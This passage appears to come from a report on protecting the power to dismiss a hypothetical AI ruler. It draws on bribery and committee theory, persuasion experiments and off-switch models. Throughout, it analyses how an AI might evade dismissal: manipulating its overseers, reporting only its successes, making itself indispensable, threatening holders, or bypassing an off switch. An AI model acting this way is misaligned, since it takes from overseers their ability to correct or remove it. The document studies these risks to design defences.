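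A holder may also want to prove how they voted in order to collect the bribe. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), has jurors publish a scrambled version of their vote before revealing it, so that they can't copy one another. But a juror can still prove their vote by sharing it along with the secret number used to scramble it, since anyone can check these against the published version. To prevent bribery, a ballot has to stop voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to.

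All of this is much harder if the briber is an AI that can watch its overseers. It might run the phone network and the cameras, and it might have written the software that counts the votes. Even with paper ballots in a sealed room, it may know the nine well enough to guess how each voted. It could make up for some wrong guesses by promising more for a decisive vote, since it doesn't expect to pay. It may not need to watch the holders if they think it can. Ascencio and Chang's *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* reports a survey experiment in Mexico in which merely receiving goods from a candidate weakened people's confidence that their vote was secret.

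### Conscience, reputation and contracts

Dal Bó's result assumes that holders care only about money and the outcome, but few people would betray their country for a dollar. He also considered voters who care how they vote, because of their conscience or because others will see it. Suppose the shame of voting to keep a bad AI is as bad for a holder as losing $40,000, whether or not the vote is decisive. The briber now has to pay six holders just over $40,000 each, or about $240,000. Buying the sixth vote ensures that no single vote is decisive. With only five, the briber would also have to cover each holder's $100,000 loss, for a total of about $700,000.

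Conscience works equally well whether or not the AI can see the votes, but a secret ballot fails if it can. Reputation works only if the public can see the votes. Dal Bó advised keeping votes secret unless public pressure on individual members is strong and well informed, so he thought secrecy right for general elections but often wrong for legislatures. He added that if the briber has a spy who sees the votes anyway, the public may as well see them too. An AI ruler could see the votes itself, so the case for open voting is stronger for the people with the power to dismiss it than for most committees. But a public that gets its news and statistics from the AI's ministries may not be well informed, and might shame the holders who vote to dismiss the AI.

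Holders could also bind one another. Dal Bó's example is a contract under which anyone who votes for the bad project has to pay those who vote against it. The members can make capture as expensive as they like by raising the penalty. He saw political parties as a rough substitute, because they can punish members who break ranks. The nine holders would need open votes and a court willing to enforce the contract against the AI's wishes. Five holders who wanted to extort a port from a good ruler could also use such a contract to keep one of them from backing out.

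Payments that depend only on the result would not require open votes. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, Lazrak and Zhang (2025) studied a committee whose members can make enforceable promises to pay one another if a reform passes or fails. Groups of any size can revise the promises together, but nobody can withdraw one without the recipient's consent. Under these conditions, a reform passes if it benefits the members as a whole, because those who gain most compensate the others. A holder who badly wanted the AI gone could pay a lukewarm colleague in the same way. But Lazrak and Zhang consider only the committee's welfare, which here leaves out ten million people, and their model has no outside briber.

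Dal Bó's other remedy was to let the members change the voting rule after they have heard the offers. In a secret preliminary vote, the nine could decide that the AI stays only if all of them agree to keep it. Every vote would then be decisive, and the briber would have to pay all the bribes that had been cheap to promise. The protection depends on how many members must agree to the change. If all nine must agree, the briber can block it by fully compensating one member, for about $100,000. If any member can make the change alone, blocking it costs about $900,000, but any member can then also dismiss the AI.

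### When every vote counts

Dal Bó's scheme works because the briber can collect more votes than it needs, so it fails when the briber needs all of them. If keeping the AI takes nine votes out of nine, each holder knows their vote could end its rule, so each wants the full $100,000. Requiring unanimity to keep the AI is therefore the most expensive arrangement for anyone protecting a bad ruler.

Letting any one of the nine holders dismiss the AI also makes a good AI ruler easier to remove, because the mining company has to win over only one person. A holder might not wait for an offer and could instead demand a favour from the AI every month, with nearly as much bargaining power as a sole holder would have, and the other eight could do the same.

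If dismissal requires all nine votes, the mining company would have to pay every holder in full to remove the AI, but a single holder could keep a bad AI in power. That holder could be corrupt, frightened or sincerely mistaken. The table gives the approximate price of causing each failure, assuming that the wrong result costs each holder $100,000 and that holders have no other preference about how they vote.

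| Holders who must agree to dismiss | Keeping a bad AI, open votes | Keeping a bad AI, secret votes | Removing a good AI, open votes | Removing a good AI, secret votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | $900,000 | $900,000 | Almost nothing | $100,000 |
| 5 of 9 | Almost nothing | $500,000 | Almost nothing | $500,000 |
| 9 of 9 | Almost nothing | $100,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

If a briber can see how the holders vote, no voting threshold makes it expensive both to buy a dismissal and to block one. If the votes are secret, majority rule at least makes the two equally expensive. A higher threshold, which lets a minority of holders block a dismissal, makes a dismissal more expensive to buy but cheaper to block.

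### Larger and anonymous committees

Other economists have argued that adding members does protect a committee. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) suggests that this is one reason committees exist. In its model, someone appoints experts to judge a project whose value to society is equally likely to be anywhere between −*S* and *S*. A self-interested applicant gains *v* if the experts approve it. Every expert knows the project's exact value, so the only reason to appoint more than one is to make bribery costly.

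Votes are secret and approval must be unanimous, so none of this contradicts Dal Bó. The applicant has to win over the least corruptible member and has to pay everyone else the same. Let *μₙ* be the expected corruptibility of the least corruptible of *n* members, measured by how much social harm they will accept per unit of bribe. Of each unit the applicant spends, that member gets only 1/*n*. A first small bribe is worth offering if the extra chance of approval, multiplied by *v*, exceeds the expected cost. It isn't worth offering if

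*μₙ*/*n* ≤ *S*/*v*.

In the paper's example, *v* equals *S* and the members' corruptibility follows an exponential distribution with an average of 25, so most members are below the average and a few are far above it. Then *μₙ* is 25/*n*, the condition becomes 25/*n*² ≤ 1, and five members are enough. If all the members were known to be equally corruptible, the committee would need 25. Much of the protection comes from the chance that somebody on the committee is unusually honest.

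For an AI ruler, *v* is the value of staying in power, which might be enormous. If it were a hundred times as large, the committee would need 50 members. The unanimity rule also matters more for an AI ruler than for a project, because rejecting a project leaves things as they were, and nobody in the basic model pays members to reject one. If 50 people had to agree to keep an AI in office, a hostile company could approach all 50 and would need to win over only one to remove it.

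Keeping the members anonymous is often better than adding members. With the same numbers, Name-Correa and Yildirim found that one unnamed expert from a pool of 25 is as safe from bribery as five named ones, because the applicant doesn't know whom to pay and so would have to spread the money over the whole pool. With a pool of only nine, the best policy is to announce that three will decide but not which three. Announcing the number matters because whoever appoints the committee would otherwise be tempted to save money by quietly shrinking it.

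Anonymity fails if members can identify themselves to a briber. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* proposes a system for reversing transactions on the Ethereum blockchain in which judges know they are on a case but can't prove it to anyone, and don't know who the other judges are. The system publishes their names only after they have all voted. This is a good defence against bribes, but publishing the names would expose the judges to revenge. The defence also works only if nobody can identify the judges from their movements or reading habits, which an AI ruler might well be able to do.

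Surveillance would cause another problem if the AI's record takes effort to judge. Name-Correa and Yildirim showed that when information takes effort to acquire, only one member acquires it. The others approve the project and leave the decision to that member. They still act as decoys, since the applicant can't tell which member to bribe, but the committee in the example then needs 25 members instead of five. An AI that could see who had been downloading its accounts could tell which member to bribe, despite the decoys.

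### Buying more votes than are needed

Dal Bó's offers are complicated because each member's payment depends on how everyone else votes. He concluded that a briber who can only offer each member a fixed payment for their own vote must fully compensate a bare majority. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, showed that even these simple offers can cost much less if members are unsure how strongly their colleagues object. Their analysis also favours the members by assuming that they coordinate on the voting pattern that suits them best.

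In one example, a proposal needs votes from two of three members, each of whom would suffer a private loss between 0 and 1 if it passed. A briber who approaches only two members has to offer each of them 1, the largest possible loss, because both votes are certain to be decisive if the proposal passes. The bribes total 2.

If she makes the same public offer *b* to all three, a member accepts when *b* is greater than their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. Suppose everyone with a loss below some level *x* accepts. A vote is decisive when exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). A member whose loss is exactly *x* is therefore indifferent when *b* = 2*x*²(1 − *x*). The right-hand side has a maximum of 8/27, at *x* = 2/3. If the offer is slightly higher, no value of *x* satisfies the equation, and everyone accepts. Three bribes of 8/27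 total 8/9, less than half the price of two.

With nine holders whose losses range from nothing to $100,000, the same method gives bribes of about $14,500 each, or $130,000 in total, compared with $500,000 for buying exactly five. Tripling the committee to 27, with 15 votes needed, raises the total only to about $230,000. The published version of *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) proves that in committees large enough to allow it, the cheapest plan involves at least roughly 50% more bribes than votes needed. Requiring unanimity removes the discount, because every vote is then decisive.

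The discount also depends on everyone knowing about the offers. If the briber approaches members in private, each suspects that the briber is buying only the votes she needs, so each demands full compensation. Laws that force bribers to act in secret therefore raise the price of bribery even when they don't stop it. A briber who wants the discount has to convince members that most of their colleagues have already agreed to sell their votes.

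Louis-Sidois and Musolff saw this pattern in the case of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who went to prison for tampering with the jury at his 1962 trial. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered them little, and kept going after one reported him. According to Time's *Labor Jimmy the Jury*, the indictment described $5,000 for one juror, $5,000 for that juror's son, and help with a promotion for another juror's husband. The charge at that trial involved about a million dollars in illegal payments.

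The case fits the theory less neatly than it seems to. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict or acquit, so Hoffa could not have collected spare votes for an acquittal, and he needed only one holdout to avoid conviction. The jury failed to agree, and the judge declared a mistrial. Hoffa's position was closer to that of an AI that could be dismissed only if all nine holders agreed.

### Silver or lead

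A successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, so it can cost less than a successful bribe, which usually has to be paid. When Name-Correa and Yildirim let the applicant threaten members as well as bribe them, the condition for keeping a committee safe became *μₙ*/*n* ≤ *S*/(*v* + *T*), where *T* is the most the applicant can credibly spend on punishing people. In the example where five members were enough to deter bribes, ten are needed if *T* is three times *v*.

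An AI ruler would have trouble convincing holders that it will punish them for dismissing it, because a dismissal that takes effect quickly also takes away its control of the police. A threat to punish them for trying and failing is more believable, because the AI would still have the police. A holder who thinks that only three others will vote for dismissal then has good reason not to be the fourth, so the AI may stay in office even though all nine want it gone. Secret votes help here, as before, because the AI has to know whom to punish.

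Threats also work on people who can't be bought. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) takes its title from the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between silver and lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. An honest official who refused the bribe faced the bullet. In June 2002 the guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 Colombian mayors. Two months later it had killed two of them, and 222 had resigned. FARC might not have been able to kill hundreds of mayors if they had all refused to resign, but each had to decide alone whether to risk being one of the few who refused.

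Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats. For a ruler that directs the prosecutors and advises the newspapers, these would be easier to arrange than a shooting and harder to trace. In their model, threats also make public office less attractive, so able people stay away. They argue that immunity from prosecution can reduce corruption where the courts are weak, because it removes one way to threaten officials. Some immunity seems sensible for holders facing an AI that runs the courts, though it would also protect a holder who had taken a bribe.

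Protecting the holders only against bribes may put them in more danger. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) studied local politicians in Italy and found that better-paid ones did more to prevent corruption in public contracts. They were also less willing to cooperate with criminals, who attacked them more often as a result. If a country pays its nine holders enough to make them hard to bribe, it should also give them bodyguards who don't take orders from the AI.

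## Manipulation by the AI itself, even a well-meaning one

Manipulation changes a holder's beliefs, while bribes and threats change what the holder stands to gain or lose. Manipulation can therefore work on someone who is neither greedy nor afraid, and who will afterwards think the decision was their own.

An AI that rules well and cares about the country can still have a motive to manipulate the people who hold the power to dismiss it. Suppose it notices that a mining company is courting five of the nine holders. If it could make those five think slightly better of its record than they should, it would save ten million people from a wrongful dismissal. An AI that was indifferent both to dismissal and to what came afterwards would have no such motive.

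### Earned trust and capture

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) divides people's power to override an AI into capacity and propensity. Capacity means that the switch exists and people can throw it. Propensity is how likely they are to do so. An AI can lower the propensity without touching the capacity. If it succeeds completely, people keep their votes and the constitution stays the same, but they never dismiss the AI.

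A good ruler also produces low propensity, because nobody wants to dismiss it. Clark therefore looks at how the holders came to be content. If they see the AI's conduct accurately, remain fully able to dismiss it, and choose not to, the AI has earned their trust. If the AI has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate, it has captured them. It might falsify the unemployment figures, let the only rival system fall into disrepair, or tell each holder in private that the other eight are satisfied. An outsider could not distinguish capture from earned trust, because in both cases the nine holders appear content and no vote takes place.

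Under Clark's test, an AI's influence is legitimate when its conduct affects what the holders see, which in turn affects how they vote. Capture occurs when the AI changes what they see without changing its conduct. The test is to imagine that the holders' picture of the AI had to match what it actually did. This would leave the AI worse off if it had captured them, but not if it had earned their trust.

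An AI could mislead the holders without saying anything false, by reporting only its successes. If it ran 1,000 programmes and 700 failed, it could brief the holders on 50 that worked. A random sample of 50 would have included about 35 failures, and the holders would have thought much less of the AI. By Clark's test this is capture, but a rule against lying would not prohibit it.

The test is harder to apply to an AI that is trying to be fair. A ruler that makes a hundred thousand decisions a day has to leave nearly all of them out of any briefing, and choosing the important ones takes judgement. Nobody can observe whether the AI would have picked the same 50 programmes if the holders had no vote. It seems better to let the holders pick the cases, or to draw them at random. The AI would still write the descriptions, so somebody would also have to check a few of them by visiting the programmes.

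### Too useful to dismiss

An AI can also lower its risk of dismissal without misleading anyone, by making itself indispensable. Clark compares such an AI to a bank that is "too big to fail". It is not obvious whether an AI that lets itself become indispensable has captured the holders of the power to dismiss it.

Clark counts reliance on an indispensable AI as trust if the overseers have accurate information and recognize how much they depend on it. This test fits some cases badly. Suppose the AI runs the power grid better than the engineers did, and the engineers retire. The overseers know exactly what has happened. They may also think the AI a poor ruler and keep it only because they fear a blackout, which few people would call trust. Whether the reliance counts as trust hardly matters for meaningful correction, since a bad ruler stays in office either way.

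The AI's attitude to substitutes is more revealing, because the AI stops being indispensable once people have an alternative. An AI could train human grid operators, pay for a rival system, and hand over the payment network for a week every year to prove that people can still run it. This would cost money and make the AI easier to dismiss. Another AI might cancel the yearly drill as wasteful, and it would have a good case each time, but after twenty cancellations nobody could remove it. The holders would probably do better to make the drills compulsory than to try to work out the AI's motives.

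### The price of nine people's autonomy

A benevolent goal may not rule out capture. An AI that wants to maximise the total welfare of a population can't gain by harming people in general, but Clark's main argument is that this doesn't protect the few people who oversee the AI on the population's behalf.

Overseers sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as fear of lawsuits or political pressure. An AI that is sure of its own judgement will count the chance of such an intervention as an expected loss, so it has something to gain from manipulating them. Suppose each of the ten million citizens has a welfare of 100, for a total of a billion, and the AI calculates that freedom from dismissal would let it achieve 0.4% more, or 4 million. Manipulating the nine holders can't reduce their welfare by more than 900, which is all they have. Anyone who only adds up welfare will find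 that the gain is more than four thousand times the harm.

Clark states the condition with three quantities:

- *ρ* is the number of overseers divided by the number of people whose welfare the AI counts.
- *μ* is the share of an overseer's own welfare that manipulation destroys. It is at most 1.
- *N* is what the AI would gain by capture, after all costs and risks, as a share of the most it could achieve.

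The AI's own goal deters capture only if

*N* ≤ *μρ*.

Since *μ* can't exceed 1, this requires *ρ* ≥ *N*. The overseers' share of the population must be at least as large as the share of the goal that capture would gain.

For AI as a whole, Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers, roughly the staff of the leading laboratories and their regulators, among 8.1 billion people. This makes *ρ* about 0.0000025, so the goal deters capture only if the gain is below about 1/400,000 of the goal's worth. To deter a capture worth a thousandth of the goal, the world would need about 8 million overseers. In a community of 10,000 with 200 overseers drawn from its own members, *ρ* is 0.02, and the goal could deter captures worth up to 2% of it. With nine holders among ten million people, *ρ* is less than one in a million, so the goal deters capture even less than it does with Clark's 20,000.

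These are the favourable cases. If the AI counts only happiness, a deceived holder who feels fine has lost nothing, so *μ* is zero. If the AI doesn't count the overseers' welfare, as when a company's staff supervise an AI that serves only its customers, it gives no weight to harming them.

### What would deter it

Everything now depends on *N*, and Clark declines to give it a value because nobody has measured the things it depends on. His formula is

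*N* = *qΔ* − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*) − *S*.

Here *d* is the loss the AI expects from dismissal if it does nothing, *q* is the chance that a campaign of manipulation works, and *Δ* is how much of the expected loss a successful campaign removes. *c* is the loss from running the campaign itself. *p* is the chance that the campaign provokes a dismissal that would not otherwise have happened, and *d*′ is the loss from that dismissal. *S* is what the country loses because misled overseers do their work less well.

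Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI faces a 10% chance of a dismissal that would lose it 0.2 of its goal, so *d* is 0.02. A campaign that uses resources worth 0.001 has a 0.8 chance of halving *d*, and *S* is also 0.001. There is a 1% chance that the holders find out and dismiss the AI at once, which would lose it 0.2. Then *N* = 0.008 − 0.001 − 0.0018 − 0.001 = 0.0042. To deter this by numbers alone, the country would need at least 42,000 holders. But if the chance of discovery rises from 1% to 5%, *N* falls to −0.003, and capture isn't worth attempting however few holders there are. With these numbers, a few good investigators would protect the country better than thousands of extra holders. Clark likewise recommends making influence expensive and easy to detect, as well as spreading the veto more widely.

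He also names three changes to the AI itself. The first is to make it treat the overseers' autonomy as a constraint, so that it must not interfere with any overseer's judgement, whatever it might gain, just as a decent doctor doesn't weigh the benefits of deceiving a patient.

Another is a definition of welfare that includes being governed accountably. Capture then harms everyone under the AI's rule, so it no longer matters that the holders are few. If living under a ruler that nobody can really dismiss lowered the welfare of each of the ten million citizens by just 1 of their 100 units, capture would lose 10 million units and gain only 4 million. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) gives a reason to count this as a real loss even if the AI rules kindly. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them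 at will, whether or not they use it. People ruled by a kind AI would then be unfree in the same way as a pet with a kind owner. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and the public can stop them if it isn't convinced. An AI that has captured the holders doesn't meet this condition, because they can no longer stop it.

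Both changes have to survive training. Clark points out that AI systems tend to learn the parts of a goal that their makers measure, and income and health are much easier to measure than whether people are governed accountably.

The third is an AI that values being corrected. If honest overseers would catch some of its mistakes, an AI that captures them loses those corrections. If *F* is the value of the corrections, again as a share of the goal, the condition becomes *N* ≤ *μρ* + *F*, and *F* doesn't shrink when the overseers are few. In the invented example *F* would have to be about 0.0042, meaning the AI would have to believe that its overseers prevent mistakes worth about 0.4% of everything it could achieve. *F* falls as the AI becomes more competent. An AI that overrates itself will underestimate *F*, and may capture its overseers when leaving them alone would serve its goal better.

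Even for an AI that values none of these things, the argument covers only manipulation aimed narrowly at the overseers. If the AI falsifies national statistics and misleads all ten million citizens, the harm counts ten million times over, and the welfare goal may well rule it out. But a narrow campaign may gain less, because holders also respond to newspapers, colleagues and public anger, which the campaign doesn't change. *N* also can't exceed what the AI contributes to welfare, so a minor system has little to gain, but this limit matters less for a ruler, which contributes a great deal.

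Clark also tested whether AI systems can find this reasoning for themselves. He gave eight leading models an abstract description of an agent that has a settled goal, might be overridden by its overseers, and considers their corrections worthless. He then asked what follows. Six of the eight concluded in most of their answers that the agent had reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This shows that the incentive is easy to spot, but not that any of these models would act on it.

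### An AI that is unsure of its goal

The description Clark gave the models assumed that corrections are worthless. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens without that assumption. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

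Suppose an AI ruler thinks a pension reform has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 to the country and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the holders can tell whether the reform is good or bad, and switch the AI off only when it is bad, deferring to them is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, a gain of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

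The result depends on how well the humans judge. If the holders make the wrong call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting as long as *e* is below a third. If the AI is 99% sure the reform is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will defer only to holders who are wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A ruler that thinks its holders judge as poorly as toddlers will likewise conclude that they should not be able to dismiss it.

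The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. An AI ruler would have many other sources, because a government has surveys, court records and millions of letters of complaint. Designers can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible either, because an AI with no idea what people want is useless to them.

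The robot in this game can't persuade the human, but the game's logic suggests why an AI that is uncertain about its goal wouldn't want to. Such an AI values a holder's vote as evidence about whether its plan is good, and a vote it obtained by manipulation doesn't provide that evidence. Clark accepts that his argument fails for such an AI. He conjectures that AI systems nevertheless usually have settled goals, because present training methods don't build in uncertainty about the goal, but he offers no proof.

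An AI that is uncertain about the goal may still act without the holders' approval if it knows things that they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI with different private information. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, but new code crashes it. If the AI always waits for approval, the pair score 1 on average. They score 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

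Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing it doesn't. An AI ruler and its nine holders would be much closer to the second case. Telling the holders more would solve this if the AI could pass on everything it has observed, but with partial measures, the AI in some cases defers less after the human learns more or after the two gain a limited way to communicate. An AI ruler couldn't fit its knowledge of a whole country into a briefing, so the holders would be relying on partial measures.

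### How persuasive AI already is

An AI that wanted to manipulate its holders would need to be able to change minds, and recent experiments leave little doubt that AI can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 AI models, which argued for assigned positions across 707 issues. After conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points toward the AI's position in the average condition and an estimated 15.9 points in the most persuasive one. Among participants the researchers contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

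Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but made the AI somewhat less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing than the same model without that instruction. An AI that truthfully reported only its successes might therefore be nearly as persuasive as one that lied.

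In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reported similar experiments conducted during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

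AI now also persuades better than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. Coaching by the same AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

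Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

But dismissing a ruler takes votes, and opinions don't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the AI had its largest effect on people who already agreed with the petition. An AI ruler might likewise find it easier to get a lukewarm supporter among the nine to vote than to convert an opponent. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and these results may not apply to a decision about who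 governs a country.

### Nine well-briefed holders

None of these experiments tested people with formal power over an AI. The participants were mostly members of the public who had signed up for paid online studies and were talking to a stranger. Someone with the power to dismiss an AI ruler would have staff, months to think, and rivals of the AI eager to argue the other side. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points for someone at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points for someone at the 75th, so being well informed helped only a little.

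The participants were also not good at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Holders could ask staff to check each claim, which the participants had little chance to do in a quarter of an hour. But the staff would probably rely on official statistics, which the AI's ministries compile.

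The fact that the effects fade is reassuring only if the AI gets one conversation. A ruler could have weekly conversations for years with the people who can dismiss it. It could also time a conversation for the evening before a vote, when even a short-lived effect is enough.

A small shift in each holder's vote can also produce a larger shift in a committee's decision. Suppose that each of the nine holders would vote to dismiss a bad AI with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least five votes is about 0.73. If the AI's arguments lower each holder's probability by 10 points, to 0.5, the chance of dismissal falls by about 23 points, to 0.5. The experiments measured agreement with political statements, not the probability of a vote, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

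The AI lost its lead over the best humans when it had to write at human length and speed, so the holders of the dismissal power could limit how much an AI ruler may submit to them and how fast it may reply. They could also hear an opposing case of the same length, and wait a few weeks between hearing the AI and voting, though the wait would keep a bad ruler in office longer. Nobody seems to have tried these measures on a body like the nine holders.

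### When the checks fail together

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that if the holders of the dismissal power can't follow the AI's arguments, several other checks would fail at the same time, because they depend on the same ability. He compares a highly capable AI with a central bank, which parliaments hold to account by inspecting its records, making it explain itself, and replacing its leaders. A bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators because their own economists can see whether inflation is on target.

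An AI far more capable than its overseers weakens all three checks at once. The overseers can open its records and question it, but they can't understand the records or judge the answers. They can punish bad performance only if they recognise it and the AI can't get around the punishment. Suppose each check misses a bad ruler one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they always fail together because they depend on the same ability, which the overseers lack, all three miss it 20% of the time, and a fourth check of the same kind doesn't help.

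People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, such as surgeons, because they can see the results. Rost considers this the most promising basis for accepting an AI's authority but doubts that it would work if the gap in ability were very large. The AI's decisions change so much that nobody can say how the country would have fared without it, and the AI can predict which figures people will judge it by and shape them. Ferejohn's advice to judge a ruler by the whole country's results is vulnerable to this. If all nine holders look at child mortality, the AI can improve that figure by neglecting something nobody measures, and only the AI may be able to tell that the figure no longer reflects what people care about.

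The AI would also gain power by succeeding. A legislature that sees it run the hospitals well may put it in charge of the schools and then the courts, and each step would be lawful and perhaps sensible.

This also creates a problem for the distinction between trust and capture. Clark defines trust as requiring holders who can judge the AI's conduct. He accepts that if they no longer can, his test counts all their contentment as capture, even when the AI has been entirely honest. That stretches the word "capture", because nobody has manipulated anyone. "Faith" might be a better word. Holders who have only faith in a ruler may be right about it, but they cannot tell if they are wrong, so they cannot begin to correct the mistake.

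Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical AI that far exceeds every human institution, and he has no measurements of how large the gap must be before the checks fail. He also distinguishes reasoning people can't see from reasoning they could never understand. COMPAS, a sentencing tool that American courts have used, is an example of the first kind, since its workings are hidden only because its maker claims them as a trade secret. If the reasoning of advanced AI is also merely hidden, better tools for reading it could restore much of the oversight that Rost expects to fail.

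He suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another. The limit would exclude much of what governments do, including pensions and climate policy, where the results take decades to appear. A second AI could read the ruler's records and tell the nine holders what the ruler had left out. The holders would then have to decide whether to believe the second AI, which they may be no better able to judge than the first. But the two AIs would be less likely to mislead them in the same direction if a different company had built the second one and it had no stake in who governed.

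## Supermajorities, and mandates that lapse unless renewed

Holders who are bribed, frightened or misled do harm by voting the wrong way or not voting, so an obvious defence is to change the number of votes needed to dismiss the AI. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority to remove a head of state. A country that fears a mining company will buy five of its nine holders could require seven votes for dismissal.

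Suppose dismissal takes *k* of *n* holders. Anyone who wants to remove a good ruler has to control *k* of them. Anyone who wants to protect a bad one has to leave fewer than *k* willing to dismiss it. If *n* − *k* holders refuse, there are still exactly *k* left, so blocking takes one more refusal, or *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always have the same sum:

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1.

| Holders who must agree to dismiss | Holders needed to force a dismissal | Holders needed to block one |
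|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

With nine holders the sum is always 10, so each extra holder that the mining company needs for a wrongful dismissal is one fewer that a bad ruler needs to stay in office. Appointing more holders raises the sum, but for any given number of holders, a threshold that protects more against one danger still protects less against the other. The table also counts holders rather than the money needed to bribe them, and under Dal Bó's scheme five votes can cost a briber hardly more than one.

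### Honest mistakes

Holders of the power to dismiss will sometimes misjudge the AI even if nobody has captured them. Suppose each of the nine holders judges it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *j* of them are right is the number of ways to pick *j* holders from nine, multiplied by 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁹⁻ʲ. This gives 0.302, 0.302 and 0.134 for seven, eight and nine holders, so if dismissal takes seven votes, the holders remove a bad ruler with probability 0.74. If it takes only five, the probability rises to 0.98, because the cases in which exactly five or six are right (0.066 and 0.176) also count. Holders remove a good ruler only if enough of them are mistaken to meet the threshold, so the same formula applies with 0.2 and 0.8 swapped.

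If the ruler has captured two holders, only seven honest ones are left. A threshold of five then requires at least five of those seven to be right, which has probability 0.85. A threshold of seven requires all of them to be right, which has probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21.

| Chance of dismissal | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ruler, all holders honest | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Bad ruler that has captured two holders | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0 |
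| Good ruler, all holders honest | 0.020 | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 |
| Good ruler, outsiders have captured two holders | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

Under the 7 of 9 rule, a bad ruler must capture three holders to be certain of surviving. With only two, it still survives about four times in five, because all seven honest holders must vote to dismiss it and at least one usually makes a mistake. The number needed to block a dismissal therefore overstates how much capture a supermajority can withstand.

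Voting more than once helps if the holders judge afresh each time. A bad ruler facing a threshold of seven then survives three votes in a row with probability 0.26³, or about 0.02. Three votes at seven therefore remove a bad ruler as reliably as one vote at five, and they remove a good one with a probability of only about 0.001, compared with 0.02. Repeated voting could ease the trade-off, but it takes longer. It also requires errors that don't repeat, and a holder who misread the accounts in March will probably misread them again in April.

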